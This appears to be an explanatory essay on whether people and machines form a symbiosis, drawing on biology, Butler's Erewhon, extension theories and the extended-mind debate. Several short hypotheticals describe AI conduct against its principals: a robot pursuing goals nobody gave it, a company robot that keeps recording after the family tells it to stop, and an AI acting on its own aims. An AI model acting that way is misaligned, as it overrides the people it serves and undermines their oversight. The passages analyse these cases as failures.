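# Humans and technology as a symbiotic relationship, and whether it should be expected to last with advanced AI

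## What it means to call people and machines symbiotic

Human–machine symbiosis is the idea that people and machines form a close and lasting association, as two species can. The comparison dates from the 1860s, when a sheep farmer in New Zealand published it as a warning. A century later, the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider made it a goal for engineers, using the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it as his model. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the comparison more important, because AI systems and robots can take over work that once needed a human partner. One question is whether the association would last if machines could do nearly everything that people do. Another is whether a lasting association would be good for people, since an association can last for years and still harm one partner, as a tapeworm harms its host.

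### The biological word

The German botanist Anton de Bary introduced the term "symbiosis" to biology in an 1878 lecture. *English translation of Heinrich Anton de Bary's 1878 speech* (Oulhen, Schulz and Carrier, 2016) gives his definition as the living together of "differently named organisms", meaning organisms of different species. The definition doesn't require either organism to benefit. De Bary's first example, and in his view the best known, was the parasite that spends its whole life on or in another creature. He then described Azolla, a water fern with a blue-green alga living in a small cavity in each leaf, and admitted that he had no evidence that either partner benefited the other. Later in the lecture he proposed two broad kinds of symbiosis, an antagonistic kind in which the partners fight and a mutualistic kind in which both benefit, and added that no exact boundary separates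 them.

In everyday speech a symbiotic relationship is one that benefits both sides, and for much of the twentieth century many biologists used the word that way too. Martin and Schwab (2012), in *Symbiosis*, trace the confusion from the 1890s onward. Some authors credited de Bary with this narrow meaning. In 1937 a committee of the American Society of Parasitologists pointed out the error, but it recommended neither usage and asked authors to define the word whenever they used it. Textbooks have since moved back towards de Bary's broader meaning, though most biologists add that the association must be intimate and many that it must be permanent.

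The choice of meaning matters for machines because anyone who calls people and AI symbiotic in the narrow sense has already claimed that both sides gain. Someone who uses the word in de Bary's sense has claimed only that two unlike parties live closely together for a long time, and still has to show who gains.

Biologists classify symbioses by their effect on each partner's fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. In a mutualism, both partners gain. Peas, clover and other legumes feed sugar to bacteria called rhizobia in their roots, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. In a commensalism, one partner gains and the other is unaffected, as when a mite rides on a beetle to a new feeding place. In a parasitism, one partner gains in a way that harms the other. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, writing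 in ScienceAlert, give the example of the head louse, which lives on human blood, makes its host itch, and soon dies if it falls off.

A partner can benefit from a relationship without needing it. Biologists call a partner obligate if it cannot live without the other and facultative if it can. Chlamydia bacteria are obligate because they reproduce only inside a host's cells, while the host does well without them. The legume is facultative in good soil. Khadempour, in *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, points out that the plant makes fewer root nodules for its bacteria where the soil is rich in nitrogen, but could not survive alone in soil with none. Khadempour therefore treats dependence as a matter of degree, which can change for the same pair and differ between the two partners.

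De Bary had already seen one-sided dependence in the lichen, which is a fungus and an alga growing as one body. The alga can live by itself, but the fungus dies soon after it sprouts if it finds no alga. The fungus makes up most of the lichen's bulk and looks like the host, so de Bary described the relationship to his audience as a host depending on its tenant.

One partner in a symbiosis may come to depend on the other without ever benefiting from it. Moran, Ochman and Hammer (2019), in *Evolutionary and ecological consequences of gut microbial communities*, suggest that some apparent benefits of gut microbes reflect an evolutionary "addiction". If an animal's ancestors always had a certain microbe in the gut, the animal may have evolved to rely on it simply because it was there. The animal would then sicken without the microbe, yet be no better off than if the microbe had never arrived.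 Hammer has applied the idea to people in an interview with Inverse. It remains a hypothesis, but it shows the weakness in a very common argument about technology, that a machine must have improved people's lives because they would suffer if they lost it.

### Butler's two writers

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. It described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, and said that human beings were breeding their own successors. Butler expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would probably be comfortable, because machines would need people to breed, feed, nurse and bury them. He wrote that "our interests are inseparable from theirs, and theirs from ours."

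Butler then reversed his position. He wrote that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, so people should destroy every machine at once. If they cannot, he argued, that proves their servitude has begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because he was a satirist and signed the letter with a pseudonym, Cellarius.

J. B. Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a letter to the same newspaper, recalled that Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) began with this piece. The novel's narrator visits a country that got rid of its machines in a revolution, and he reads the treatise that prompted it, "The Book of the Machines". In the novel, Butler divided the argument between two writers.

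The first writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He answers the objection that machines cannot breed by comparing them to red clover, which sets seed only if a bumblebee carries its pollen. Clover still has a reproductive system, and the bee is part of it. People, who use machines to build other machines, are likewise part of the machines' reproductive system. He also thinks people depend on machines, and says the human race would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make tools. He wonders whether people may end up as a kind of parasite on the machines, a "machine-tickling aphid".

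Two different relationships hide in that argument. A bee pays for its nectar by carrying pollen, and an aphid takes sap and gives the plant nothing. The first writer passes from one to the other without saying what would have to change in between, but the change is easy to name: people would go on living off machines after they had stopped doing anything the machines needed. Readers who expect the machine to play the parasite should notice that Butler gave people the part. (Whether bee and clover are a symbiosis at all is a point on which biologists differ. De Bary had no objection to including pollinators, while Martin and Schwab quote later authors who leave them out as too brief an acquaintance.)

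The second writer replies that machines are limbs outside the body, which makes man a "machinate mammal". Other animals have only the limbs attached to their bodies, he says, but people also have detached ones, such as a spade that lengthens the forearm. He also sees a danger that people will neglect their own bodies, which will waste away as machines relieve them of effort. Later theories of technology as an extension of the person develop his view. In the novel he loses the argument, and his countrymen destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

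The two writers disagree about whether a machine is a part of us or a separate party. Either could accept that we would be extinct within six weeks of losing our machines, since losing an arm and losing an indispensable partner are both disasters. If a machine is a part of us, we have no relationship with it that could be fair or unfair, and there is no other party to exploit us. If it is a separate party, we can ask which side gains more, which could leave, and what keeps the relationship going.

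A workable test is whether a machine can do well while its user does badly. People stop using a spade that hurts them. Smartphones are harder to judge, and Brown and Brooks recently revisited the Erewhonian argument about them in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. According to Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, their paper calls phones "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made the phone and its apps. *Smartphones*, published by Brown's university, the Australian National University, describes a relationship that was helpful at first but went bad, with users and phones resembling hosts and parasites at least some of the time. Brown adds there that users cannot just put the phone down, because they now rely on it for some of their memory and navigation.

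The views of both of Butler's writers partly fit this device. When it shows its owner the way home, it works much like a limb, but when it holds her attention for an advertiser, it serves someone else's purposes. So whether a given machine is part of its user or a separate party may have no single answer, because it depends on whose purposes the machine is serving at the time.

### What a machine could gain

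De Bary defined symbiosis as a relationship between organisms, which machines are not. The comparison can still hold, provided something on the machine's side can go better or worse. Biologists often know little about what one partner gets from a symbiosis. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, note that the benefits to microbes of living in a host are less well understood than the benefits to the host. But biologists know what to measure, whereas for machines that is unclear, and there are at least three candidates.

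In the first sense, a type of machine gains when people build more copies of it. Butler's 1863 letter already describes the mechanism. Usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, and Butler thought that clocks might one day go extinct while watches flourished. A machine doesn't need a mind to gain in this way, just as a virus doesn't need one to have fitness. But this standard is too easy to meet, since even paper clips meet it very well. The number of copies is even harder to interpret for software, because an operator can run ten thousand copies of one AI model today and ten tomorrow, and it is far from obvious that anything is worse off.

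The second is continued operation, where an individual machine benefits when people power it, mend it and keep it running. This doesn't require a mind either, but it does require some standard of what counts as working, which an ordinary machine's designers or users set. Continued operation can also conflict with increasing the number of copies. A firm that scraps its old robots to buy a larger fleet ends up with more robots, but the old ones no longer run. Butler's first writer in *Erewhon* recognized this, remarking that machines bear people no malice for destroying a whole race of them so long as a better one follows.

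The third candidate, satisfied goals, does require a mind. How much of a mind depends on what "goal" means. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense that it brings a room back to a set temperature, but nobody supposes it is better off at twenty degrees. For a machine to benefit, the goals would have to be its own, held in states that represent an outcome and steer the machine towards it. Many philosophers would also require feeling, so that the outcome mattered to the machine. Butler's first writer sees this difficulty and tries to answer it with the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the window. If that is not consciousness, he asks, what is? But the example supports at least as well the view that behaviour can look purposeful with no mind behind it.

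For most machines so far, the safer way to define benefit is by how many copies are made or how long the machine stays in operation. Anyone can measure these without taking a view about machine minds. The measures help predict which machines will persist, but they give people no reason to care, for a machine's sake, whether it does.

Some of what looks like a machine's gain goes to other people. Brown and Brooks say that phones parasitise time, attention and personal information in the interests of technology companies and their advertisers. The parasite is then the company, which uses the phone to feed.

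Claims that people gain from machines need the same care. They should rest on how well people's lives go, and population size is poor evidence of that. Butler reassured his readers that eating meat had, on balance, made farm animals happier. It has certainly made them more numerous, but a breed can be numerous while each animal in it lives badly. People kept by machines might likewise multiply, or merely survive, without living well.

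### Five ties

"Symbiosis" covers several distinct ties between people and machines, and each has its own way of breaking.

- Machines carry out human intentions, and this tie breaks when a machine steadily acts on aims that no person gave it or would endorse.
- People need machines, and this tie breaks when people could give the machines up without serious loss.
- Machines need people to build, power and repair them, and this tie breaks when machines can do all of that themselves.
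- People and AI together do better than the better of the two alone, which is called complementarity, and this tie breaks when adding the weaker partner no longer improves the result.
- The fates of people and machines are joined, and this tie breaks when one side can flourish while the other declines.

The ties can fail separately because they rest on different facts. Khadempour similarly places a symbiosis on separate scales for gain, dependence and how the partner passes from one host to the next. Suppose that an AI system reads X-rays so well that a doctor's second look only adds mistakes. Complementarity has ended for that task, but the hospital depends on the system more than before, the system depends on its electricians as much as before, and it still does what the hospital wants.

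An AI system might begin to pursue its own aims while running in a data centre that people staff and supply. It would no longer act on people's intentions, but it would still need them to keep it running, so they could bargain with it or at least switch it off.

Needing each other is easily confused with succeeding or failing together. Aphids and their Buchnera bacteria do succeed or fail together, because the mother passes the bacteria directly to her embryos. If an aphid dies without young, its bacteria leave no descendants either. People and machines are not tied this strictly. Machines that needed human technicians would need only some technicians, and could go on multiplying while most other people grew poorer.

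People would be worst off if they still needed machines but machines no longer needed them. They would then be like the fungus in a lichen, which depends on a partner that can live without it. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines could not exist without people. But in the same paragraph he conceded that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, which undermines his reason for expecting kindness.

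## Machines as extensions of human bodies, minds and intentions

Butler's second writer, who called a spade a detached limb, lost the argument in *Erewhon*, but philosophers have since built theories on his idea. Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, calls them extension theories. These are accounts in which artefacts replicate, amplify or supplement human faculties, and Lawson traces the basic idea back to Aristotle.

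If a machine is an extension of its user, it carries out her intentions and has none of its own that could conflict with them. Whether a machine that plans and acts for itself can be an extension depends on how the term is defined. Some theorists count a tool as an extension if it resembles the human body, some if it feels like part of its user, and some only require that it serve a purpose.

### From organs to intentions

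The German philosopher Ernst Kapp published the first detailed version of the idea that tools extend the human body in 1877. He believed that toolmakers unconsciously model what they make on their own bodies. A hook is modeled on a bent finger, and a bowl on the hollow of a hand. Kapp also compared telegraph cables to nerves and the railway network to blood vessels. He thought that people often notice the likeness only afterwards. He also held that form and function go together, so a tool meant to increase an organ's power has to take its shape from that organ.

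A single tool with no matching organ would refute that last claim. In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, Brey (2000) offers fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as examples. A follower of Kapp could compare the net to webbed fingers, but Brey answers that anything resembles anything else in some respect. Kapp's appeal to the unconscious makes his theory even harder to test, because a net-maker's denial that she had ever thought of her fingers would not count as evidence against it.

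In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described every technology as amplifying or accelerating something people already do with their bodies or minds. He based the comparison on function rather than form. In his account, the wheel extends the feet, clothing extends the skin, and radio extends the ear over long distances. Electric media take over the central nervous system's work of storing and sorting information, and he expected computers eventually to extend consciousness itself. He thought people would discard any extension that did not increase their power and speed.

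Brey's counterexample is the electric light. No human faculty gives off even a modest amount of light, so a lamp has nothing to amplify. Explosives, electromagnets and roads pose the same problem. A defender of the extension view can always find a description abstract enough to cover both a machine and a human faculty, such as that an ionizer and a hand both "transform matter", but then almost anything would count as an extension.

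The philosopher David Rothenberg argued in *Hand's End* (1993) that an artefact mainly extends a human intention, and only secondarily a human faculty. On this account, a lamp counts as an extension because somebody wanted to see after dark. He also argued that technology can extend only the faculties we understand mechanically, such as seeing or gripping, and he thought that judgement, morality and "the sense of place" were not among them.

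Rothenberg also noticed that tools, in turn, change what their users want. Users with new wants find shortcomings in the tools they have and address them with further tools. This complicates any claim that a machine serves its user's intentions, since some of those intentions may exist only because the user has the machine. For example, someone who buys a car to get to work may later move to a house where nobody could live without a car.

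Brey proposed that artefacts extend the means by which people realise their intentions. He found it hard to make sense of the idea that a tool could stretch or carry the intentions themselves. People start with natural means, which are the limbs, senses and mental powers they can control, and artefacts add to these. In his example, an apple hangs ten feet above a person in a tree she cannot climb. She cannot get it with her body alone, but she can with a long stick, a ladder or a chainsaw.

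On this view, a tool need not resemble an organ or do an organ's job. Brey calls a tool amplificatory if it does something the body already does, as a telephone helps hearing, and complementary if it does something new, as a magnet does. Steinert (2016), in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, adds the extreme case of someone who wants to propel subatomic particles, for whom a particle accelerator may be the only means.

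Brey's theory also covers objects that work by agreement. A dollar bill buys lunch only because people collectively treat it as money, and a wedding ring signals marriage for a similar reason. Both are still means to an end, as are things nobody designed, such as a stone picked up in the woods or a trained ox.

Brey says that his thesis has no counterexamples, but that may be because it is nearly true by definition. He suggests that people design technical artefacts to function as extensions, and that this distinguishes them from natural objects. If so, we learn very little from the claim that every artefact is an extension. The thesis becomes informative when we ask whose intentions a particular machine helps to realise.

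Steinert sorts the literature into four positions, which treat technology as an extension of the human organism, of the lived body and the senses, of intentions and desires, or of faculties and capabilities. Kapp's view falls under the organism, Rothenberg's under intentions, and Brey's fits best under capabilities. The lived body is the body as a person experiences it, and neuroscientists have been able to study the claim that tools can become part of it.

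### Tools that the body takes in

A blind man who has learned to use a cane feels the kerb at its tip rather than the handle in his palm. He stops noticing the cane and perceives through it. The American philosopher Don Ihde called this an embodiment relation. Brey contrasts the cane with a door we open or a nail we hammer, which we still experience as separate objects.

Brey divides tools that do a job the body can also do into those that work with an organ and those that replace it. A telescope helps the eye see further and a megaphone makes the voice louder, while an infrared detector and a speech synthesiser work without the eye or the voice. A car replaces the driver's legs as her means of travelling along the road. Only a tool that works with the body is a candidate for embodiment.

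The best-known experiment was on Japanese macaques. They don't normally use tools in the wild, but according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* they can learn to pull in food with a hand-held rake in two weeks of intensive training. The neuroscientist Atsushi Iriki and his colleagues recorded from neurons in the parietal lobe that respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of things near it, before and after the monkeys learned to use the rake. Afterwards, these neurons also responded to the sight of objects in the area that the monkeys could reach only with the rake.

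*The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, a review that covers the study, notes that the enlarged region faded when the monkey fetched the food with its hand instead. Macaques that trained intensively with pliers showed similar results in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

*Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes a study in which Quallo and colleagues looked for changes in brain structure by taking magnetic resonance images of three adult macaques during rake training. Grey matter increased by up to 17 per cent at the points that changed most. The earliest changes appeared after one week, and growth generally peaked when the animals stopped improving at the task. One of the areas that grew surprised the researchers, who had been watching a different one. The sample of three animals was very small.

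Iriki's group concluded that the monkey's brain had taken the rake into its picture of the body. A more cautious reading is that these neurons track where the animal can act, and that a rake lets it act further away. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* says the result can be described either as the hand extending towards the tool or as the body's picture of itself absorbing the tool. The recordings fit both descriptions. The monkey was moving the rake itself and watching what happened, so these results don't suggest that a brain would treat a machine as part of the body just because the machine was doing useful work elsewhere.

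### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the British philosopher Andy Clark and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers made a bolder claim, about the mind. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Kirsh and Maglio, whose measurements they use, calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not just to put it in place.

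Clark and Chalmers conclude that some of the player's thinking happens outside the player's head. Their rule, which later writers call the parity principle, is that a process in the world counts as thinking if it would count as thinking in the head. Under this rule, the location of a process doesn't matter. The rule doesn't define what makes a process thinking in the first place, and much of the later debate is about that question.

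Clark and Chalmers then turn from processes to beliefs, which the philosopher Gertler calls the more contentious part of their argument. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears of the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

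Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They argue that this adds a step to every explanation of what he does without explaining anything more, just as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives 51st Street, so he walks there. Any difference between the two men's beliefs must then lie outside their heads.

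A source of information must meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at it easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Clark and Chalmers treat the first three conditions as crucial but doubt that the fourth is essential, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998, they thought the internet would probably not meet the conditions for most people.

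Clark and Chalmers also answer the more obvious objections. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but Inga's memory could also fail if a surgeon tampered with her brain or she drank too much. Otto has to read the entry, but a creature whose memories appeared as text in its visual field would still be remembering. They don't claim that conscious experience extends into the notebook, and they accept that experience may depend only on what is inside the head.

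The most persistent objection to the extended mind thesis is that it confuses what a mind uses with what a mind is made of. Philosophers usually summarize this as "coupling is not constitution." *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the objection to the earliest responses to the thesis, naming the philosophers Adams and Aizawa, and later Rupert. Someone reading in bed has to stop if her lamp goes out, but nobody concludes that the lamp is part of her mind. Critics say the same of a notebook that someone relies on to remember things. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls the alternative embedded cognition, the view that thinkers rely heavily on their surroundings but that those surroundings are never literally parts of the mind.

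Defenders answer that a close connection to a person was never meant to be enough to make an object part of the mind. The object must also do something we would call thinking if it happened inside a skull. Storing an address and supplying it on demand passes this test because it is part of what memory does, but nothing a lamp does would pass. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* describes this position as extended functionalism, on which a resource counts as cognitive because of its function, not its location.

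That is a good answer to the lamp example, but it leaves open how alike the functions have to be. Human memory can blur an address over the years or merge it with another one, but Otto's notebook doesn't. The two do the same job only when that job is described coarsely, and neither side has an agreed way to decide how detailed the description should be.

Some defenders have stopped relying on likeness. *From computers to cultivation* sets beside the parity principle a "complementarity principle", on which an outside resource can belong to a thinking process because it adds something that the brain lacks, as pencil and paper do when we multiply very large numbers. (Complementarity in this sense concerns what minds consist of, not how well people and AI perform together.)

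How closely a machine is integrated into someone's thinking matters more for the bond between them than whether it counts as part of that person's mind. Otto would be helpless without his notebook whether it is part of his mind or only supports it. The philosopher Richard Heersmink, quoted in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), measures this integration along several dimensions, including how lasting the connection is, how far the user trusts the information, and how much the tool changes the way she thinks. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* similarly argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, whoever disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off.

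Chatbots fit Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind badly because those conditions require automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, while a sensible user of a language model checks its output. It concludes that people who use a model well are consulting it, not extending their minds with it. Oddly, this means that a careless user who accepts whatever appears on the screen comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's looser term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance.

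Clark now recommends less trust in generative AI. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Frankel (2025) reports Clark's advice to treat it as "a colleague that sometimes has great ideas" but is sometimes completely wrong. Clark says that the more people think before turning to it, the better their "hybrid cognition" will be. He also worries about what happens to people if a power cut or cyberattack makes the service unavailable. He does not regard extending the mind as good or bad in itself.

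In 1998 Clark and Chalmers allowed that a collaborator, or one partner in a very interdependent couple, might hold some of another person's beliefs, but only with a high degree of trust. A colleague whose suggestions need checking doesn't have that trust. So on Clark's advice to treat a chatbot as a colleague, it seems to be a separate party rather than part of the user's mind, as Otto's notebook is part of his.

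In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asked a question, their program searched the database and gave the model the most relevant passages along with the question. They asked whether the database extended the model, as the notebook extends Otto, and decided that it did not. Because the paper is about extending the model, it is poor support for the popular claim that ChatGPT extends its users.

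Automatic acceptance also leaves people open to tampering. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them memorise it. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

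A notebook stays the same unless someone changes it. Oliveira (2025), in *Repensando as interações humano-IA por meio da mantenabilidade*, argues that AI must meet an extra condition, maintainability, to count as part of a person's mind. He worries that an AI system that understands human psychology may shift people's goals and choices without their intending it. Rothenberg makes a similar point about tools that create new wants, but a chatbot can tailor its influence to each person.

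### One household robot

Suppose a family leases a robot with wheels, two jointed arms, two cameras and a microphone. When someone tells it to tidy the kitchen, it clears the table, loads the dishwasher and throws away what it classes as rubbish. It also records where it last saw things such as the car keys. The leasing company updates the software and keeps some of the video. The robot's abilities are all of familiar kinds.

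Kapp's theory would count most of a kitchen-cleaning robot as an extension of the human body, because its arms and grippers have the form of human arms and hands. Kapp thought that the whole human body served as a model for machines, though the robot's wheels fit this idea less well. But shape is a bad guide to whether a machine is an extension. If an engineer put the same software into a cabinet that moves plates with suction cups, the kitchen would get just as clean, yet the theory would no longer count the machine as an extension because it has no arms.

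McLuhan could count both the cabinet and the robot as extensions of people, since both lift, carry and wipe, as people do. He believed that every extension numbs the faculty it extends, and called this process "self-amputation". The claim seems more plausible for a machine that washes the dishes while the family sits down than for a telescope, which leaves the eye as busy as before.

The robot doesn't count as an extension of its owner's body if an extension must become part of the lived body. She doesn't feel the plates through its grippers, and she may be asleep while it works. She experiences it as an object in the kitchen, sometimes one that is in her way. If she put on a headset and steered its arms herself, it would be more like the macaque's rake, and with practice she might come to feel that she was reaching with it. The same robot could then be an extension of her body while she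 steers it but not while it works on its own.

Clark and Chalmers's theory applies to a different part of the robot, its record of where the keys are. This record could be part of the owner's memory if she always asks for it, can get it easily and believes the answer. But she never knew where the keys were before the robot told her, so the record fails the condition that she accepted the information in the past, which Otto's entries meet. Someone who insists on that condition would call the record a source of new information. Either way, the theory gives no reason to count the dishwashing as part of her mind.

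Rothenberg's theory easily accounts for the instruction to tidy up, because the robot carries out the family's intention. A child's drawing on the kitchen table is a harder case. Deciding whether it is rubbish or a keepsake takes judgement, which Rothenberg thought no technology could extend. If the robot throws the drawing away, one might say that the designers have mechanised judgement after all, or that the robot has replaced judgement with a crude rule. Rothenberg's limit is the more useful warning here, because the family can hand over the action and still care how a person would have judged.

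Brey's theory still applies to the family's robot where the other theories don't, because the family wants a clean kitchen and the robot adds to their means of getting one. The theory applies whatever the robot looks like, whether or not anyone feels things through it, and even if it works out the steps for itself. Brey had already allowed for helpers that work out the steps. In one example, a landlord who can't calculate how much rice to plant hires an expert to do the sum and labourers to do the planting. Brey counts the expert as an extension of the landlord's mind and the labourers as extensions of his body.

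The theory lasts so long because its only test is whose intentions a thing serves. On this view, a robot would stop being an extension if it consistently acted on aims that nobody had given it or would endorse. A robot that drops plates while cleaning a kitchen would still be an extension, though a poor one, like a blunt knife.

Brey's theory is so broad that even people can count as extensions. The rice planters extend the landlord, but they also earn wages, have reasons to leave, and can be treated badly by him. Butler's two writers seemed to force a choice between the machine as a part of us and the machine as a separate party, but in Brey's sense of "extension", something can be both. Calling a robot an extension of its owner therefore describes what it does for her now, and offers no reassurance that it lacks aims of its own or will go on serving hers.

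### Whose extension it is

Brey noticed that one artefact often serves several people in different ways. A seat belt protects the driver from injury and saves the insurer a payout. A pair of jeans covers the wearer and advertises the manufacturer. Similarly, the robot cleans the family's kitchen and supplies the leasing company with video. Decades earlier, McLuhan had asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?" and warned against leasing our senses to private companies.

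A seat belt can serve both a driver and her insurer without harm because both want her to survive. It is harder when interests conflict. Suppose a family tells a company's home robot to stop recording in the bedroom. The robot is the family's extension in the respect that matters to them if it stops, but the company's if it keeps recording because the company wants it to. In this sense, the phones that Brown and Brooks describe as parasites on their users' attention are extensions of companies.

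In *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, Pieper (2024) asks whether modern technology, especially energy technology and AI, is humanity's strategy for dealing with nature or a strategy some people use to gain at the expense of others. He argues that extension theorists tend towards the first answer because they look at one user with one artefact and leave out the many people elsewhere who make the artefact possible.

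Pieper contrasts them with writers who describe technology as a fetish. The term comes from Karl Marx, who used it for the mistake of seeing a relation between people as a property of a thing. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, for example, argues that machines in rich countries seem productive in themselves only because their users overlook the cheap labour, land and energy that come from poorer ones. Pieper also mentions critics of AI who point to its growing demand for energy and to the low-paid workers who label data.

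He illustrates the clash with a calculation that the social critic Ivan Illich published in 1974. Illich counted the hours people spend driving and added the hours they work to pay for the car, its fuel, its insurance and its upkeep. Counted that way, the car moved its owner at less than 6 kilometres an hour, hardly faster than walking. Yet someone whose family lives 300 kilometres away can drive there in three hours. Both descriptions are correct, but the first covers a year of owning a car and the second covers a single trip. On the fetish view, even Illich's calculation overstates the car's speed, because it leaves out the hours that people in other countries spend making the car and supplying its fuel.

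Pieper's own proposal borrows from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a technology works by simplifying. A driver can make a car move by pressing a pedal, without knowing how the pedal does it. Pieper adds that the driver can ignore two kinds of causes. Some are physical, like the burning of fuel, and follow laws no one can change, while others are social, like the terms on which people extract the fuel, and could be different. When everything works, it is easy to mistake the social causes for physical ones. An airport strike makes the difference visible again, because the planes stay on the ground even though they are in perfect order.

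The implications for extension theory depend on whether machines could exist without the inequality. Pieper contrasts Hornborg with the geographer David Harvey, who thinks that capitalism misuses technologies which would still be useful under fairer arrangements. Hornborg thinks that modern technology would cease to exist if the unequal exchange stopped. Pieper cites studies of global trade supporting the claim that poor regions send rich ones more labour, energy and land than they get back. These studies are evidence that the transfer happens, but not that no machine could run without it. If wages were fairer, household robots might simply cost more and fewer families might have them.

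So Harvey's position seems safer, but Pieper's complaint about extension theory still applies. The claim that "technology extends human capabilities" doesn't specify which humans. The family can do more with its robot, while the people who label the images used to train it may be able to do less with their day. Brey's theory can account for both effects if we apply it to each person separately, not just to the user.

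People can also extend machines. The historian Lewis Mumford used the term "megamachine" for the labour forces of the ancient world, in which an absolute ruler used thousands of people as parts to build pyramids and roads. A modern version would put a computer system at the centre. Clark has argued that the human organism remains the core of any extended thinking. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this view with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which people online would supply part of a machine's thinking. If the household robot got stuck and a remote worker looked through its cameras to free it, she would briefly fill this role.

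On Brey's account, a worker who takes instructions from a machine would still be extending somebody, most likely the company that pays her, just as the pyramid builders extended the king. The machine could take the king's place only if it had intentions of its own for her to carry out.

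## Robots and AI agents that choose their own actions

Brey's theory counts the household robot as an extension of the family even when it plans its own work, provided the plan serves something the family wants. That leaves open how much a machine can decide before it stops carrying out anyone's intention. People can delegate to a machine in four degrees:

1. **Direct control.** The owner puts on a headset and steers the robot's arms herself.
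2. **A fixed routine.** She presses a button, and the machine runs through steps that its designers chose in advance, as a dishwasher does.
3. **A goal with free choice of means.** She asks for a tidy kitchen, and the robot works out how to produce one.
4. **A goal the machine has set.** The robot starts collecting batteries from the neighbours' sheds, for a purpose that nobody gave it.

The last two degrees are hard to tell apart because a machine that chooses its own means sets itself small goals all the time. A robot told to tidy the kitchen may first have to find the dustpan. Nobody gave it that goal, but this would be worrying only if the robot kept looking for the dustpan after the floor was clean, or after the family had told it to stop. A subgoal belongs to the third degree as long as the machine drops it once it no longer serves the goal that people gave.

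### Aristotle's living tools

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined shuttles that wove cloth and plectrums that played the lyre by themselves. If every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", he wrote, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters no slaves. He didn't dwell on the difference between obeying and anticipating. Instead of just following an order, a loom that anticipates has to predict what its owner would want, and its prediction can be wrong.

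Aristotle counted people as instruments, so for him something could choose its own means and still be an instrument. In his example, a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. Aristotle called the slave a part of the master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame". He argued that a part and its whole have the same interests, so a master and a slave who are suited by nature to their roles share an interest and can even be friends.

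That argument gets the order wrong. We can say that an arm shares its owner's interests only because it has none of its own. Someone captured in war and sold had plans, perhaps children, and good reason to run away. Calling her a part of her master did not remove those interests, and it gave him an excuse to ignore them. Some of Aristotle's contemporaries thought slavery existed only by law and was therefore unjust. He granted that they were partly right, and that master and slave have no common interest where slavery rests only on law and force. He still defended it for people who he thought could follow reason without possessing it, though he admitted that slaves and free men often lack the bodily differences that would tell them apart.

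Brey's definition of an extension would cover enslaved rice planters as well as paid ones. Calling a kitchen robot an extension wrongs nobody if the robot has no interests. But a future machine might have goals that matter to it, and people could then wrong it even if it did exactly what they wanted. Calling it an extension could hide that wrong, as it did for the slaves in Aristotle's account of the household.

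### Machines that people meet as others

Don Ihde, who described the blind man's cane as embodied, also noticed that people treat some machines as if the machine were somebody. In *The robot as other*, Kanemitsu (2019) describes the other three relations in Ihde's scheme. In a hermeneutic relation, people read a device, such as a thermometer. In a background relation, a device such as a heating system runs unnoticed. In an alterity relation, people interact with the machine itself, as when someone uses a cash machine that stands in for a bank teller.

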